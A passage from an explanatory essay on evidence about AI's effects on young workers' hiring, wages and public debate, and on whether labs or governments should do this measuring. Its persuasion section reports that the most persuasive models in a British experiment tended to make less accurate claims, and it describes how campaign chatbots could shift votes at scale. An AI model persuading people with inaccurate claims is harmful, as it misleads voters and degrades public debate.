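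The data showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations while growing by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

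Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused this. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, although that could be because AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Young people who can't get exposed jobs may also take less exposed ones, which would lower employment in one group and raise it in the other, so the gap would overstate the number of jobs lost.

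The employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help workers. This is the strongest reason to suspect AI, since high interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The study is good evidence that young workers in exposed occupations are falling behind and moderate evidence that AI is part of the reason.

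Edlich and Slok (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how employers are adjusting. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, their paper from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed but base pay hardly did. Averages across all ages could hide a fall in hiring among the young, but that wouldn't explain why the studies disagree about pay. A government relying on them wouldn't know whether to subsidise hiring or top up wages.

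### A persuasion study

The best recent evidence on public debate is still the AI Security Institute's 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults. The researchers compared a control group with people who had talked to a persuasive model, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training and prompting affected persuasiveness more than model size or tailoring arguments to the individual. In one part of the experiment, more than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

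Unlike the payroll study, this one can establish cause, because the researchers randomly assigned people to conversations. But it can't show what would happen in an election. The participants had agreed to have these conversations, while most voters might close the chat window. Voters would also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side.

The number of people reached could matter more than the model. Suppose an election has 30 million voters, and a campaign's chatbot changes the vote of 4% of the people who talk to it. The campaign gains 12,000 votes if 1% of voters talk to the chatbot, and 360,000 if 30% do. A test before release might estimate the 4%, but it couldn't predict how many people would talk to the chatbot. If both sides used equally good chatbots, the gains might cancel out, but voters would still hear more false claims, since the most persuasive models in the British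 study tended to be less accurate. The election result would be a poor measure of that damage to public debate.

### Whether any of this has changed a release

There seems to be no public case of a lab delaying or withholding a model because of labour statistics or a population-level study of persuasion. Google DeepMind's manipulation tests could in principle stop a release, but they measure how one model affects volunteers in an experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic leave such concerns out of their main frameworks for severe risks.

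Payroll data describe the combined effect of every model that employers were already using, so a lab can't use a bad figure in June to decide whether to release a particular model in July. Holding back one model might achieve little if employers could buy a similar one elsewhere. Labs could more reasonably use the results to guide product design and pricing. If further research confirmed that automation reduces junior hiring and augmentation doesn't, a lab could design its products to keep users more involved, but it would have a commercial reason not to, because many customers are paying for automation.

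One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run social-impact evaluations only if these help sell the product or affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to evaluate manipulation, but not necessarily job loss or concentrated power.

### Who should do the measuring

One view is that governments and independent researchers should answer these questions, because a lab sees only its own customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Claude at work appears in two companies' records, while someone who never got a job because of AI may not appear in either. Governments can combine tax and employment records from every industry, and they have the authority to decide whether cheaper services are worth the loss of some jobs. Labs also have a stake in the answers. One developer said of bias that, in the current political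 climate, "it's something we downplay."

Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every setting where people will use them. They want governments to make gathering evidence a goal in its own right and to judge any AI policy partly by whether it improves public knowledge of how people use AI and how it fails.

The other view is that only labs have the necessary data. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they can't see what millions of people ask it to do. They also can't reliably find out how much energy a lab used or how it treated its content moderators. For this reason, Reuel and colleagues found almost no outside evidence on moderators' conditions.

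Both views are right about what the other side lacks, so labs need a practical way to share data with outsiders. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard reporting templates and legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith. Outsiders should also choose some of the questions, since a company that controls both the data and the questions can avoid subjects that might embarrass it. Sharing data can put users' privacy at risk, because conversations with chatbots are often very private, but researchers need only totals by task and occupation for most of this work.

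For now, studies of these effects depend on what companies choose to publish. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment using records that ADP provides. The best argument for AI's role in the hiring gap rests on the distinction between automation and augmentation, which comes from Anthropic's classification of its own customers' conversations. If Anthropic stopped publishing its Economic Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could still measure the gap each month, but they would lose their main way of telling whether it followed AI use.
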